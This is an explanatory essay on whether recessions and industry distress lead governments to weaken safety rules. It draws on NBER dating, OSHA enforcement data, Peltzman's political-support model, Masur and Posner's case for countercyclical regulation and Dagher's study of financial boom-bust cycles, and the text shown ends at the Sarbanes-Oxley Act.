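# Do economic downturns weaken technology safety regulation, and would AI rules be rolled back?

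## Downturns, safety rules and the ways a rule can be weakened

Safety regulation consists of the legal duties that governments place on firms to reduce harm from their products, workplaces and emissions. Compliance costs money, and when money is short, firms and their allies often ask for relief. Governments have long had to decide whether to grant it for workplaces, air pollution, cars and banks, and now they face the same decision for artificial intelligence. Nearly all AI safety law dates from after 2020, and the last US recession ended in April of that year, so nobody has yet seen how such law fares in a US recession.

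### Three kinds of downturn

A recession is a broad fall in output and employment that lasts more than a few months, so a downturn in a single sector never counts as one. In the United States, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, decides after the fact when a recession began and ended. Its committee considers how deep, widespread and long the fall was, and an extreme result on one of these can make up for a weak result on another. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, this is why the collapse of early 2020 counts as a recession even though it was very short.

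Industry distress is a narrower kind of trouble, in which one regulated industry faces falling profits, closures or threatened bankruptcy, with or without a recession. The case for relief then concerns particular firms and plants, often those the rule binds, and the industry may seek relief while the rest of the economy grows. The situation is different when the public blames the regulated industry for the crash, as it blamed the banks in 2008. The firms are then financially weak but also distrusted, so a request for lighter rules may get a hostile hearing. These situations can overlap, as in 2009, when the United States had a deep recession, a banking crash and two carmakers in bankruptcy.

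NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists eight recessions since 1969:

| Peak | Trough | Months | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | November 1970 | 11 | Nixon |
| November 1973 | March 1975 | 16 | Nixon, then Ford |
| January 1980 | July 1980 | 6 | Carter |
| July 1981 | November 1982 | 16 | Reagan |
| July 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | G. H. W. Bush |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | G. W. Bush |
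| December 2007 | June 2009 | 18 | G. W. Bush, then Obama |
| February 2020 | April 2020 | 2 | Trump |

A recession begins the month after the peak under the convention in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, so the 2020 recession consists of March and April. NBER's dating committee did not announce the December 2007 peak until a year later, so an official who eased a rule in mid-2008 could not have cited a declared recession. The trough is only the month when activity stopped falling, and jobs can stay scarce for years afterwards. This is one reason researchers often measure hard times by the local unemployment rate instead.

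### From statute to fine

Safety regulation usually has several layers. A legislature passes a statute, which sets an aim and gives an agency power to pursue it. The agency then writes the detailed rules. In the United States, it normally publishes a draft and takes public comment first. Inspectors check whether firms comply, and the agency cites and fines those that do not.

Jung and Makowsky (2013), in *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations*, describe how this works for American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created OSHA, an agency in the Department of Labor. As of 2010, OSHA had to cover more than 7 million workplaces with about 2,200 inspectors, who together made an average of 27,250 site visits a year. At that pace a typical workplace would be inspected about once in 250 years, so the agency responds first to imminent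 dangers, then to deaths and catastrophes, then to complaints, and makes routine planned visits last.

The inspector meets with management, walks through the workplace with employer and worker representatives, and holds a closing meeting about what may happen next. OSHA has six months from a violation to issue a citation. In 2010, fines could reach $7,000 for a serious violation and $70,000 for a willful or repeated one, and OSHA could reduce them for an employer's good faith, clean record or small size. An employer can negotiate with OSHA's area director or, within 15 working days, contest the citation before a separate review commission.

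Much of the law's force depends on those last steps. In Jung and Makowsky's records for 1990 to 2010, inspectors found violations in 684,372 inspections. Fines followed in 578,382 of these, and firms negotiated a reduction in 365,469. The median fine was $1,625 (in 1997 dollars) before bargaining and $1,034 after it. An inspector who issues a warning instead of a fine, or a director who accepts a low settlement, reduces what a violation costs the firm without changing the rule's text.

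Who controls the agency also matters. The president appoints the people who oversee OSHA, whereas the law shields an independent agency's heads, budget or decisions from direct political control. A rule may also have more than one enforcer. In roughly half the states, a state agency runs its own workplace safety program under OSHA's oversight.

### How a government can weaken a rule

The table runs from the most formal method to the quietest.

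| Method | What changes | How visible | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The duty disappears from the statute or the agency's rules | Very: a recorded vote or a published notice | A new statute or a new rulemaking, often years of work |
| Amendment | The duty stays, with a lower standard, fewer firms covered or smaller fines | Public, though easy to miss inside a large bill | As for repeal |
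| Delay | The duty stays, with a later start date | Public | It reverses itself, if the new date holds |
| Waiver | Some firms, or all firms for a time, need not comply | General waivers are public; those for single firms can be obscure | It expires, or the agency withdraws it |
| Budget cut | The rule stays, with fewer people to enforce it | The figure is public; the effect shows up later | The next budget, plus the time to hire and train |
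| Non-enforcement | Inspectors visit less, cite less or settle for less | Barely, except in inspection records | An internal instruction |

Strictly speaking, a rollback is a lasting repeal or weakening of what a rule requires, so only the top two rows count. A two-year delay and a repeal can look alike in a headline, but their legal effects are very different. A government can, however, keep renewing a delay until it amounts to a repeal. A sunset clause, which ends a law or a relief from a law on a set date unless someone renews it, guards against this when it applies to the relief. When it applies to the rule itself, the rule lapses unless someone acts to keep it.

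The bottom row depends on enforcement discretion, an agency's freedom to decide whom to inspect, cite and fine, and how heavily. Bank supervisors call it forbearance when they choose not to act against a firm that breaks the rules or is insolvent. Quiet methods are the easiest to reverse in principle, but someone has to notice them first, and an outsider who reads only the statutes won't see them.

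Two other ways of weakening rules don't fit the table well. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, so a single act of Congress can remove the rules of many states, whether or not it replaces them. A government can also drop a rule before it takes effect. *Should Regulation Be Countercyclical?* (Masur and Posner, 2016) begins with the Obama administration's 2011 withdrawal of an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposal for a stricter national air quality standard. A count of repeals would leave this out because no existing requirement changed. A count of government actions during recessions would also leave it out because, by NBER's dates, the economy had been growing for two years, though unemployment was still near 9 percent.

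### Why fewer injuries and cleaner air prove little

Injury and air pollution figures are a poor test of whether downturns weaken safety rules, because a slump changes both regardless of what inspectors do.

Davis (2012), in *Recessions and health*, used county employment figures and pollution readings from California between 1980 and 2000 to model how haze, carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide moved with the economy, controlling for the major air quality rules of the period. Air quality improved in downturns, which Davis attributes to fewer truck and car trips. California's unemployment rate later rose from 4.9 to 12.4 percent between 2006 and 2010, which by the model's estimates would have cut carbon monoxide by 16.8 percent and nitrogen dioxide by 12.2 percent (Tufts Now, *New Model Could Help Fill Data Gap in Predicting Historical Air Pollution*, 2012).

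Those last figures are projections, and the relationship may have changed over time. Davis, Laden and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Activity and Trends in Ambient Air Pollution*, analyzed 5,920 haze readings from 25 New Jersey sites between 1971 and 2003. Over the whole period, a rise in unemployment from 6.5 to 8.3 percent was associated with 5.8 percent less haze. The link with unemployment was strong in the 1970s but had broken down by the early 1990s, while the link with trucking jobs grew stronger.

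*Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a recent slump. It compares local areas that the 2007–2009 recession hit harder with areas that it hit less. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, fine-particle pollution was lower by an average of 0.18 micrograms per cubic meter from 2007 to 2016, about 1.7 percent of the 2006 national level. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points. If the local relationship holds nationally, which this design cannot confirm, the recession lowered pollution by roughly 8 percent. An agency could have relaxed enforcement considerably in those years and still reported cleaner air. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of lost output from that of lax inspection. If inspectors did ease off in the worst-hit places, lost output alone reduced pollution by more than the estimate.

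Davis concludes that a rule introduced in a recession will look more effective than it is, and one introduced in a boom will look less effective than it is. Spring 2020 is an extreme case. *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, a study of California, has to use the same date, the end of March, for both the pandemic shutdown and the EPA's suspension of rules. In Fresno, fine-particle levels had already fallen 74 percent during March. Clean air that April is therefore almost no evidence about whether the suspension did harm.

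Injury figures have a further defect, which is that somebody has to report the injury. Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, start from the known fact that recorded accident rates drop in recessions, and ask whether work gets safer or workers keep quiet. In their model a worker reports an injury only if the compensation is at least as large as the loss from having an accident on record:

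γ(α) ≥ V_E − V_A

Here γ(α) is the compensation for an injury of severity α, V_E is the value of the job with a clean record, and V_A is its value after a report, when the worker is more likely to lose it in the next round of layoffs. High unemployment makes losing a job worse for the worker, so the gap between V_E and V_A widens. Workers then stop reporting minor injuries, but deaths are still recorded. If underreporting is the explanation, recorded non-fatal accidents should fall as unemployment rises and fatal ones should not.

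Boone and van Ours tested this on 314 observations from 16 industrial countries between 1975 and 2001, controlling for fixed differences between countries, effects common to each year, and each country's own trend. The elasticity of non-fatal accidents to unemployment was −0.32, so if unemployment rises by a tenth, from 5 to 5.5 percent, recorded non-fatal accidents fall by about 3 percent. For fatal accidents it was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was also stronger in countries with low unemployment benefits, where losing a job hurts more, which is hard to explain by changes in the work itself. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) later found in Austrian records that workers who had reported an accident were more likely to be fired afterwards.

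Deaths are the better measure, but they also depend on the mix of jobs. Boone and van Ours found that fatal accident rates rise with the share of jobs in manufacturing and construction, so a slump that cuts construction jobs can lower the national rate without making any site safer. Nor is the flat result for deaths universal. *Higher unemployment and higher work-related traumatic fatality* reports that in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, the risk of death at work rose with unemployment between 2007 and 2018, except at the highest unemployment rates. Unemployment there never went above 6.5 percent, so I would not extend the finding to a deep recession.

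### Few recessions, and politics in the way

Records of enforcement, such as inspections, citations and fines, avoid most of these problems. But there have been only eight recessions since 1969, which is a small sample, and their effects are hard to separate from those of politics. The White House has changed party eight times since 1970, and four of those changes (1981, 2001, 2009 and 2021) came within a year of a recession.

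The effects of a downturn are hard to separate from those of a change of president. OSHA's citations began to rise in 2009, according to Labor Department figures cited in ISHN's *Obama admin ramping up worker safety enforcement, says OMB Watch* (2010). Jobs were scarce that year, but a Democratic president had also replaced a Republican in January, and a single episode cannot separate the two causes. Comparing states with different unemployment rates under the same president partly solves this problem. However, it reveals little about what Congress or a federal agency does to the rules themselves, since those usually change for every state at once.

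### "Procyclical" and "countercyclical"

Economists call a quantity procyclical if it rises and falls with the economy, and countercyclical if it moves the other way. When they apply these terms to regulation, it is often unclear which quantity they mean. *Should Regulation Be Countercyclical?* uses "countercyclical" for a policy of weakening rules in downturns and strengthening them in upturns, much as a government cuts taxes to stimulate a weak economy. Equitable Growth's *Fighting the next recession in the United States with law and regulation* uses the word the same way, with the example of bank capital requirements that are stricter in good times. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), a study of ten financial booms and busts, uses "pro-cyclical" for the opposite pattern, in which governments loosen rules in a boom.

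However, Heutel (2011), in *How should environmental policy respond to business cycles?*, calls both an emissions tax and an emissions quota procyclical if they fall in a recession. A lower tax loosens policy while a lower quota tightens it, so the same word covers opposite changes. Masur and Posner would call Heutel's procyclical tax countercyclical regulation.

It is safer to state whether governments ease rules when the economy is weak, or ease them in good times and tighten them after a crash.

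## The case that downturns weaken safety rules

People who expect governments to ease safety rules in a slump often start from a theory of what politicians want. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation mainly serves the industry it covers, because a few firms with a lot at stake organize better than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, extended the theory in January 1976. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, he wanted to study how the interests of producers and consumers interact, rather than treat regulation as a simple contest between them.

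The politician in Peltzman's model needs support from both the industry, which wants higher profits, and consumers, who want lower prices. Neither side gets everything it wants, because each extra dollar a side receives wins less support than the one before. The politician therefore favors the industry only until a further favor would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from the industry.

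A slump moves that point because firms value an extra dollar more when profits are low, so the politician gains more by helping them. Peltzman predicted that regulation would tend to favor producers in depressions and consumers in expansions. His model was about regulated prices. Applying it to safety means assuming that strict rules, like low prices, benefit the public at the industry's expense.

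### A worked example

A simple version shows how the trade-off works. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a politician chooses the strictness of a rule, s, to maximize

a·ln(A − c·s) + b·ln(s)

Here A is the industry's profit before compliance and c is the cost of each unit of strictness, so A − c·s is the profit left over. The weights a and b measure how much the politician cares about the industry's support and the public's. The politician tightens the rule until the support gained from the public, b/s, equals the support lost from the industry, ac/(A − cs). Solving for s gives

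s = bA / (c(a + b))

The table keeps c at 10 and a at 1 throughout.

| Situation | A | b | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Slump | 60 | 1 | 3 |
| Slump, and voters care less about safety | 60 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Slump, and voters blame the industry | 60 | 3 | 4.5 |

In the first two rows, compliance takes half the industry's profit, first 50 out of 100 and then 30 out of 60. The politician gives up some safety so that the public shares the industry's loss. In the last row, public anger nearly cancels this effect. If b rose to 5, the rule would be as strict as before the slump, and above 5 it would be stricter.

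So the model can yield either answer, depending on what happens to b. The politician in the model can also reset s at will, whereas changing a real rule can take years. If Peltzman was right, the effect should appear first where officials can act quickly, in rules they have not yet issued and in how strictly they enforce existing ones.

### Pressure from firms, voters and budgets

Firms in decline may also lobby harder. In *Declining Industries and Political-Support Protectionist Motives* (1982), Arye Hillman applied Peltzman's approach to industries losing ground to imports and found that a government seeking support would soften such an industry's decline without fully stopping it. Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud explained in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (2007) why a dollar spent on lobbying earns more for firms in a declining industry than in a growing one. If a growing industry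 wins a favor from government, new firms enter and compete the gain away. In a declining industry nobody wants to build a new plant, so the existing firms keep what they win, provided it isn't large enough to attract newcomers.

Both works are about trade protection and similar support, but relief from a safety rule can be worth as much to a firm as a subsidy. The argument fits an industry with expensive plants and shrinking demand, such as steel or coal, but applies much less well to a young industry in a brief recession, because new competitors would return when the economy recovered.

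Voters' priorities also change in downturns. *Business Cycle Effects on Concern about Climate Change* (2011), by Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen, found that when a US state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, they were also less likely to think global warming was happening. In California counties where unemployment rose, fewer people named the environment as the most important policy issue. In Gallup's March 2009 poll, 51 percent of Americans put economic growth ahead of environmental protection and 42 percent chose the reverse. It was the first time in 25 years of asking that a majority had chosen growth.

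In the worked example, this is a fall in b. But climate change is a distant harm, and people who worry less about it in a recession may still care about the brakes on their car. Lower concern may also do more to stop new rules than to build support for repealing existing ones. *Is Regulatory Rulemaking State-Contingent?* (Barrage, 2014) cites Lyon and Yin's finding that US states with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt renewable energy standards.

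Downturns can also weaken safety rules by reducing the money for enforcement. Many US states have budget rules that limit borrowing, so when tax revenue falls they have to cut spending, which can mean cutting inspectors. The federal government can borrow, so its agencies' budgets depend more on politics. In early 2011, with unemployment still high, the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that would have sharply cut regulators' funds, according to *Regulation, employment, and the economy* (2011), a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions. But Republicans had just taken control of the House, so the weak economy may have been more an argument for the cuts than the reason for them.

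### Two direct tests

*The Behavior of Regulatory Activity over the Business Cycle* (Amacher et al., 1985) tested Peltzman's prediction on the historical record of US antitrust enforcement, the cases that government brings against monopolies and unfair competition. Tollison, a co-author, described the result in *Public Choice and Antitrust* (1985), calling enforcement "countercyclical and cartelizing". This presumably means that agencies were more active in slumps and that their activity tended to shield firms from competition. Tollison's example is the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against certain discounts for large buyers, which protected small shops from chain stores. Tollison thought Congress designed it to buffer certain firms against losses when demand falls.

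This finding fits Peltzman's theory but is weak evidence about safety. Antitrust enforcement apparently rose in slumps, which supports the theory only because antitrust law can protect producers. Workplace inspections rarely protect them, so the equivalent finding for safety would be fewer inspections in slumps.

Counts of antitrust cases are also hard to interpret. They depend on how many firms break the law, which may change with the economy. Cases also take time to build, so some of those brought in a slump may concern what firms did in the preceding boom. Causation could even run the other way, from cases to unemployment. Tollison reports a separate estimate, made with William Shughart, that between 1947 and 1981 a 1 percent rise in Justice Department antitrust cases raised the unemployment rate by 0.17 percent of its level. That effect seems large for a small agency, but if it is real,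 a link between cases and unemployment may not show that enforcement responds to hard times. A later master's thesis, *FTC Antitrust Enforcement Relative to the Business Cycle* (Mullikin 2012), found that some types of Federal Trade Commission enforcement fitted Peltzman's model neatly and others were difficult to explain.

Barrage has a much better test because it concerns safety and avoids a problem that makes most counts of new rules hard to interpret. If an agency issues fewer rules in a recession, it may have become more lenient, or it may have received fewer proposals. These explanations can be separated in American aviation, where one agency proposes safety measures and another decides whether to adopt them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent them, with no duty to consider cost. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then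 decides whether to act, and it must weigh costs against benefits. The board's recommendations come out about a year after the accident on average, so their number depends mostly on past crashes and little on the current state of the economy.

The board also grades each response, and has rated about 80 percent acceptable since 1974. After several collisions in which a taxiing aircraft's wingtip hit another plane, the board recommended cameras or a similar aid on new aircraft. The FAA replied that the limited safety benefit did not justify the cost, and the board rated that response unacceptable.

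In Barrage's preliminary results, when growth in the airline industry was 8 percentage points lower, a typical swing, the share of the following year's recommendations that the FAA fully adopted was 2 to 3 percentage points lower. The effect is in the direction Peltzman predicted, but it is small, and the FAA still adopted the large majority of recommendations. The finding is about industry distress more than recession, and about new requirements, so it doesn't show that the agency weakened any existing rule.

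A downturn could also lead regulators to reject more safety proposals without any lobbying. If airlines fly fewer people, a given safety device prevents fewer deaths, so fewer proposals would pass an honest comparison of costs and benefits. But Barrage cites a 1990 study by Nancy Rose, which found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and near-accidents. A downturn may therefore make a safety rule more valuable while making the regulator more reluctant to issue one.

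Barrage also found that proposed federal rules were more likely to face extra cost-benefit scrutiny during downturns. This evidence is weaker, since the mix of proposals may change with the economy. But such scrutiny is an easy way to slow a rule down, and few people outside government would notice it.

### When easing a rule might be justified

In the argument so far, a slump weakens rules because politicians give in to pressure. Masur and Posner ask whether weakening them could be good policy. They argue that a safety rule raises the cost of doing business, as a tax does, so easing it in a recession might work like a tax cut. The sums are large enough to take seriously. Major federal rules issued between 1987 and 2013 cost more than $200 billion a year. By comparison, automatic stabilizers, such as unemployment benefits and the fall in tax bills when incomes drop, put an average of $285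 billion a year into the economy from 2012 to 2014.

The argument also rests on how agencies count costs. They usually estimate how many jobs a rule will destroy or create, but leave the harm of unemployment out of their cost-benefit analysis. The standard justification is the assumption that laid-off workers will soon find other work. In a deep recession many won't, so the same rule does more damage. The Obama administration reasoned this way in its 2011 ozone decision.

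Masur and Posner then attach conditions that rule out most candidates for suspension. A factory might have to install a scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from exhaust gas, and then pay to run it every year. Once the factory has paid for the scrubber and installed it, suspending the rule saves only the running cost. If the factory has yet to buy one, a suspension only postpones the purchase. At 2 percent interest, putting off a $10 million scrubber for a year saves about $200,000, which provides little stimulus.

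The firm also has to spend what it saves, and a firm with unsold stock has little reason to expand. Masur and Posner therefore think the stimulus would work best in a sector the downturn hasn't hurt, but the lobbying models predict that relief will go to industries in decline. Elsewhere in the article, they favor more relief where unemployment is worst, as in the airline industry after September 2001. The first recommendation aims to get money spent and the second to prevent layoffs, and Masur and Posner don't say which should take priority when the two conflict.

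Compliance can create jobs, too. Suspending a pollution limit may bring workers back to a factory that met it by cutting production, but it may put people out of work at a factory that hired them to run filters.

The last condition concerns the harm the rule prevents. If a water pollution rule saves lives worth $100 million a year, a one-year suspension loses that benefit, and a stricter rule later cannot recover it. Masur and Posner conclude that it generally makes no sense to suspend a rule that saves lives at reasonable cost, unless the gain in employment would be worth more than the lives and health lost.

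Their closest real candidate is a 1998 EPA rule that made pulp and paper mills switch to a safer but more expensive chemical. The agency expected the rule to eliminate 5,711 jobs and produce net benefits of $159.5 million, not counting the cost of unemployment. The net benefits come to about $28,000 per lost job. If the two figures cover the same period, the rule's costs exceed its benefits once each lost job costs society more than that, which is plausible in a bad recession. But the case against the rule is strongest before the mills have bought new machinery, because afterwards they might not switch back even if the EPA let them. The argument therefore supports delaying a new rule much more than repealing an old one.

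They draw the same distinction in their other examples. They can imagine OSHA prudently delaying new workplace rules in a recession. Transport firms could cut training or change work schedules to save money, though nobody would remove safety equipment from an aircraft. They also see a case for relaxing drug testing and measuring the effects on patients instead. That is hard to reconcile with their own last condition, because the tests are meant to find dangerous drugs before patients take them.

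Even when a rule meets every condition, Masur and Posner would relax it only if interest rate cuts and ordinary fiscal stimulus are exhausted or politically blocked. Those tools usually work better and leave the rule's safety benefit intact.

Choosing when to suspend rules is also hard. A bill introduced in 2011 by Senator Ron Johnson would have stopped significant new federal rules until unemployment fell to 7.7 percent. But unemployment can also rise because an industry is shrinking permanently. Cars replacing carriages, for example, would not have justified relaxing safety rules for makers of buggy whips. Waiting for an official recession would be too slow, since firms plan their investments about six months ahead. The remaining option is to ease rules when the Federal Reserve's main interest rate is near zero, a sign that it has little room left to cut. But the Fed kept its rate near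 zero from December 2008 to December 2015, so a temporary suspension tied to that rate would have lasted seven years, more than six of them after the recession ended.

Loosening a rule is also easier than restoring it. An agency can stop enforcing a rule overnight, but if automatic relief written into the rule proves excessive, the agency needs a full new rulemaking to remove it. Masur and Posner therefore advise agencies to err toward too little automatic relief rather than too much. They conclude that they are "uncertain whether countercyclical regulation is practical and wise."

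### Do safety rules cost many jobs?

All of this assumes that rules destroy a meaningful number of jobs, which the Economic Policy Institute disputes. From 2007, the US government asked employers why they made large, lasting layoffs. Employers blamed government regulation or intervention for about 0.3 percent of the 1.5 million jobs lost this way each year, or roughly 4,500 jobs. That is fewer than the EPA predicted would be lost to the pulp and paper rule alone. Most of the industry studies the institute reviewed found that rules had close to neutral or slightly positive effects on employment, though some careful ones found losses in particular places.

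The layoff figures don't capture decisions not to hire, and they leave out small layoffs. An average over good years and bad also can't show what a rule does in a deep recession, which is the only case Masur and Posner care about.

The institute's figures on benefits are more damaging to the case for easing. Official reviews of major federal rules from 2000 to 2010 put the benefits at about seven times the costs. At that ratio, pausing an average rule would cost the public about seven dollars in benefits for every dollar it saved firms. Most estimates cited by Masur and Posner imply that a dollar of tax cuts adds at most three dollars to output, and one survey of American evidence puts the maximum at $1.50. Even with the dollar saved by firms added, that gain is well below the seven dollars lost. Easing could be justified only for rules whose benefits exceed their costs by much less.

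Forecasts of what rules will cost also tend to be too high. According to the Economic Policy Institute, researchers at Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, compared the predicted and actual costs of 21 federal rules and found that the government had significantly overestimated the cost of 13 and underestimated the cost of three. OSHA's rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, cost about a quarter of what was predicted, partly because firms found cheaper ways to comply. An official who relies on such forecasts in a recession will delay some rules that would have eliminated few jobs.

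All of this is consistent with Peltzman's account, in which politicians seek support and don't need an accurate jobs forecast. Workers at a mill that may close know that a rule threatens their jobs, and so does their representative in Congress, but most of the people whom a filter maker would hire, or whose illness the rule would prevent, don't know that they would benefit. A rule can therefore face strong pressure for its easing even if it has little net effect on employment, and that pressure is likely to grow when other jobs are hard to find.

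## The case that booms loosen rules and crashes tighten them

Most of the evidence that booms loosen rules and crashes tighten them comes from finance. The two largest overhauls of US financial regulation in the past century came in the 1930s and in 2010, soon after banking crashes and while unemployment was high. Congress repealed the best-known part of the 1930s laws in 1999, during a stock market boom. This timing is the opposite of what we would expect if governments eased rules whenever the economy was weak.

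### Ten booms and busts

Dagher looked for this pattern in ten financial booms that ended in crashes. Nine come from a well-known list of great bubbles by the economic historians Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber: the South Sea Bubble of 1720, the American booms of the 1920s and the late 1990s, Japan and Sweden around 1990, South Korea in the mid-1990s, and the American, Irish and Spanish housing booms of the 2000s. Dagher added the English crisis of 1825 and left out the list's Dutch tulip mania, French Mississippi Bubble and a sovereign debt crisis.

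For each case, Dagher read the historical literature and judged whether government policy had fed the boom and then restrained finance after the crash. Policy here includes statutes, supervision and enforcement, as well as subsidies for credit, such as tax breaks for home buyers. Dagher did not score the cases numerically, so another reader could classify one differently. In Dagher's reading, nine of the ten fit the pattern well. Sweden fits least, because supervision there did not obviously weaken during the boom and the government kept liberalizing after the crash.

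The crisis of 1825 involved the Bubble Act, which Parliament had passed in June 1720, while South Sea shares were still high. The act barred new joint-stock companies unless Parliament approved them. The South Sea Company had pushed for it to keep rivals from competing for investors' money, but its own shares collapsed that autumn. Parliament kept the act for a century, which Dagher attributes to public hostility toward finance after the crash.

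By the early 1820s London was booming again. Investors bought the bonds of newly independent Latin American states, and the Scottish adventurer Gregor MacGregor raised a £600,000 loan for a country that did not exist. Companies recruited members of Parliament as directors to win political favors. As doubtful companies multiplied, some legislators called for stricter enforcement of the Bubble Act. Members who had invested in those companies resisted, and in June 1825 Parliament repealed the act instead. Panic followed later that year, and by the end of 1826 nearly 10 percent of English banks had failed.

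Ireland's case is closer to modern regulation. Real house prices there rose by around 190 percent between 1996 and 2006. After a series of financial scandals, the government created a new regulator in 2003, but the regulator set only broad principles and let each bank decide how to meet them. It could make bank directors confirm that their bank had met its legal obligations, but the industry objected and the regulator never did so. By 2006 almost a third of new mortgages covered the full price of the home. After the crash, voters threw out the governing party, and a series of laws from 2010 to 2013 gave the central bank much stronger powers over the banks.

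The Irish regulator's staffing costs rose throughout the boom, so anyone judging by its budget alone would have thought supervision was getting stronger. Budgets in the United States fit the pattern better. The number of staff at financial regulators fell from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s and rose again after 2008.

Dagher studied only cases that ended in a crash, which seriously limits his method. His list leaves out booms in which the government loosened rules and nothing went wrong, as well as booms in which strict rules prevented a crash. The ten cases therefore show that loosening came before many famous crashes, but they can't show how often booms lead to loosening.

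The reforms that followed were also mixed, with some loosening rules. After 1825, Parliament allowed banks more than 65 miles from London to have more than six partners, hoping that bigger banks would survive runs. Japan and South Korea deregulated parts of their financial markets while strengthening supervision.

Dagher also ran a statistical test, using World Bank surveys of bank regulation in about 100 countries between 2001 and 2011. After 2008, the more a country's banking crisis had cost the public, the more the country tightened its capital rules. (Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do.) But in the same estimates, countries that had a banking crisis tightened their rules less on average than countries that had none.

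If the estimates are taken literally, a crisis lowered the index of capital strictness by 2.92 points, and each percent of GDP that it cost the public raised the index by 0.098. A crisis would then have to cost the public about 30 percent of GDP before it led to stricter capital rules than no crisis. But the 2.92-point estimate is statistically weak, and the same threshold for supervisors' legal powers is only about 7 percent of GDP. The last survey was also in 2011, when many damaged banks had not recovered, and governments may have been reluctant to demand more capital from them so soon.

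### Why a competent politician might loosen too much

Public mood could explain much of this cycle. If voters think finance is safe, an honest politician may loosen the rules because voters want it. In a paper also titled *Regulatory Cycles*, Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) built a model in which politicians go further than the public mood justifies, even without any lobbying.

A bank in the model holds capital K and deposits D, which add up to 1. It puts a share x of the total into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one. In normal times the risky asset makes a profit, but in a recession it loses a fraction ζ of its value. If the loss, xζ, is greater than K, the bank's owners lose everything and the rest of the loss falls on other people. The owners can't lose more than K, so the bank always takes as much risk as the rules allow. The government therefore caps x. The best cap is the one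 at which a recession uses up the bank's capital and no more:

x* = K/ζ

A tighter cap gives up profitable investment, and a looser one leads to a banking crisis if a recession comes.

The loss ζ can be small or large, and voters don't know which. They think it is large with probability φ, which is low in a boom and high after a crash. A competent politician knows the true ζ, while an incompetent one knows only what voters know. Voters prefer competent politicians but have to judge them by the cap they choose, before anyone sees how the economy turns out. The incumbent's chance of re-election is

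½ + (μ − μ₀)/χ

Here μ is voters' belief that the incumbent is competent, μ₀ is the same belief about the challenger, and χ measures how much other issues divide the electorate.

Suppose that in a boom voters think a large loss is unlikely, and a competent politician knows they are right. The best cap is then loose. But an incompetent politician would pick the same cap by following the public mood, so picking it doesn't show voters that a politician is competent. The competent politician therefore loosens the cap further, to the point where an incompetent one would be too afraid of a large loss to do the same. After a crash, the same reasoning leads a competent politician to tighten the cap too much.

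These numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. The bank's capital is 10 percent of its assets. The best cap is 50 percent for a small loss of 20 percent and 25 percent for a large loss of 40 percent.

| Voters' belief that the loss is large | True loss | Incompetent politician's cap | Competent politician's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Small | 50% | 62% |
| 10% | Small | 50% | 60% |
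| 20% | Small | 50% | 58% |
| 60% | Large | 25% | 12% |
| 10% | Large | 50% | 25% |

(The other assumptions are a 10 percent chance of recession, a 5 percent profit on the risky asset in normal times, a 10 percent return on later production, a crisis cost of 2 for each unit of lost deposits, and an electoral gain from looking competent worth 0.00187 units of public welfare.)

The more optimistic voters are, the more a competent politician has to loosen the rules to stand out. With a cap of 60 percent, the bank loses 12 percent of its assets in a recession but has only 10 percent in capital. The politician's wish to look competent has therefore caused a banking crisis, when the bank could otherwise have barely absorbed its losses.

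However, the last row of the table fits the theory poorly. When voters are cheerful but the danger is real, the competent politician tightens the rule to the right level, and an incompetent one wouldn't dare to copy such an unpopular choice. So in the model, only politicians who don't understand the risk leave rules loose in a dangerous boom.

That may describe some, but not all, of what happened before 2008. In the late 1990s Brooksley Born, who headed the federal commodities regulator, warned that privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) lacked oversight. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed regulating them, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of them from the regulator's oversight. Officials had heard the warning, so lobbying or misplaced confidence in the market probably mattered more than any wish to signal competence.

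Almasi, Dagher and Prato also argue that polarization makes the overshooting worse. In their equations, the signal works only if polarization is high enough, but beyond that point more polarization reduces the overshooting, because looking competent wins fewer votes.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The two main American financial reforms of this century each followed a period of loosening. In 1995 Congress overrode President Clinton's veto to make it harder for shareholders to sue companies for fraud, and in 1998 it blocked most class actions alleging such fraud in state courts. Dagher reports that the largest accounting firms and their professional body gave about $17 million to political campaigns in the decade before the 1995 law. The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, stopped growing in real terms just as share prices began rising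 rapidly.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index then lost about three quarters of its value in the two years after March 2000, and accounting scandals brought down the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee auditors, protected whistleblowers and made companies pay for an outside check of their internal financial controls. President George W. Bush signed it, although his administration generally favored lighter regulation.

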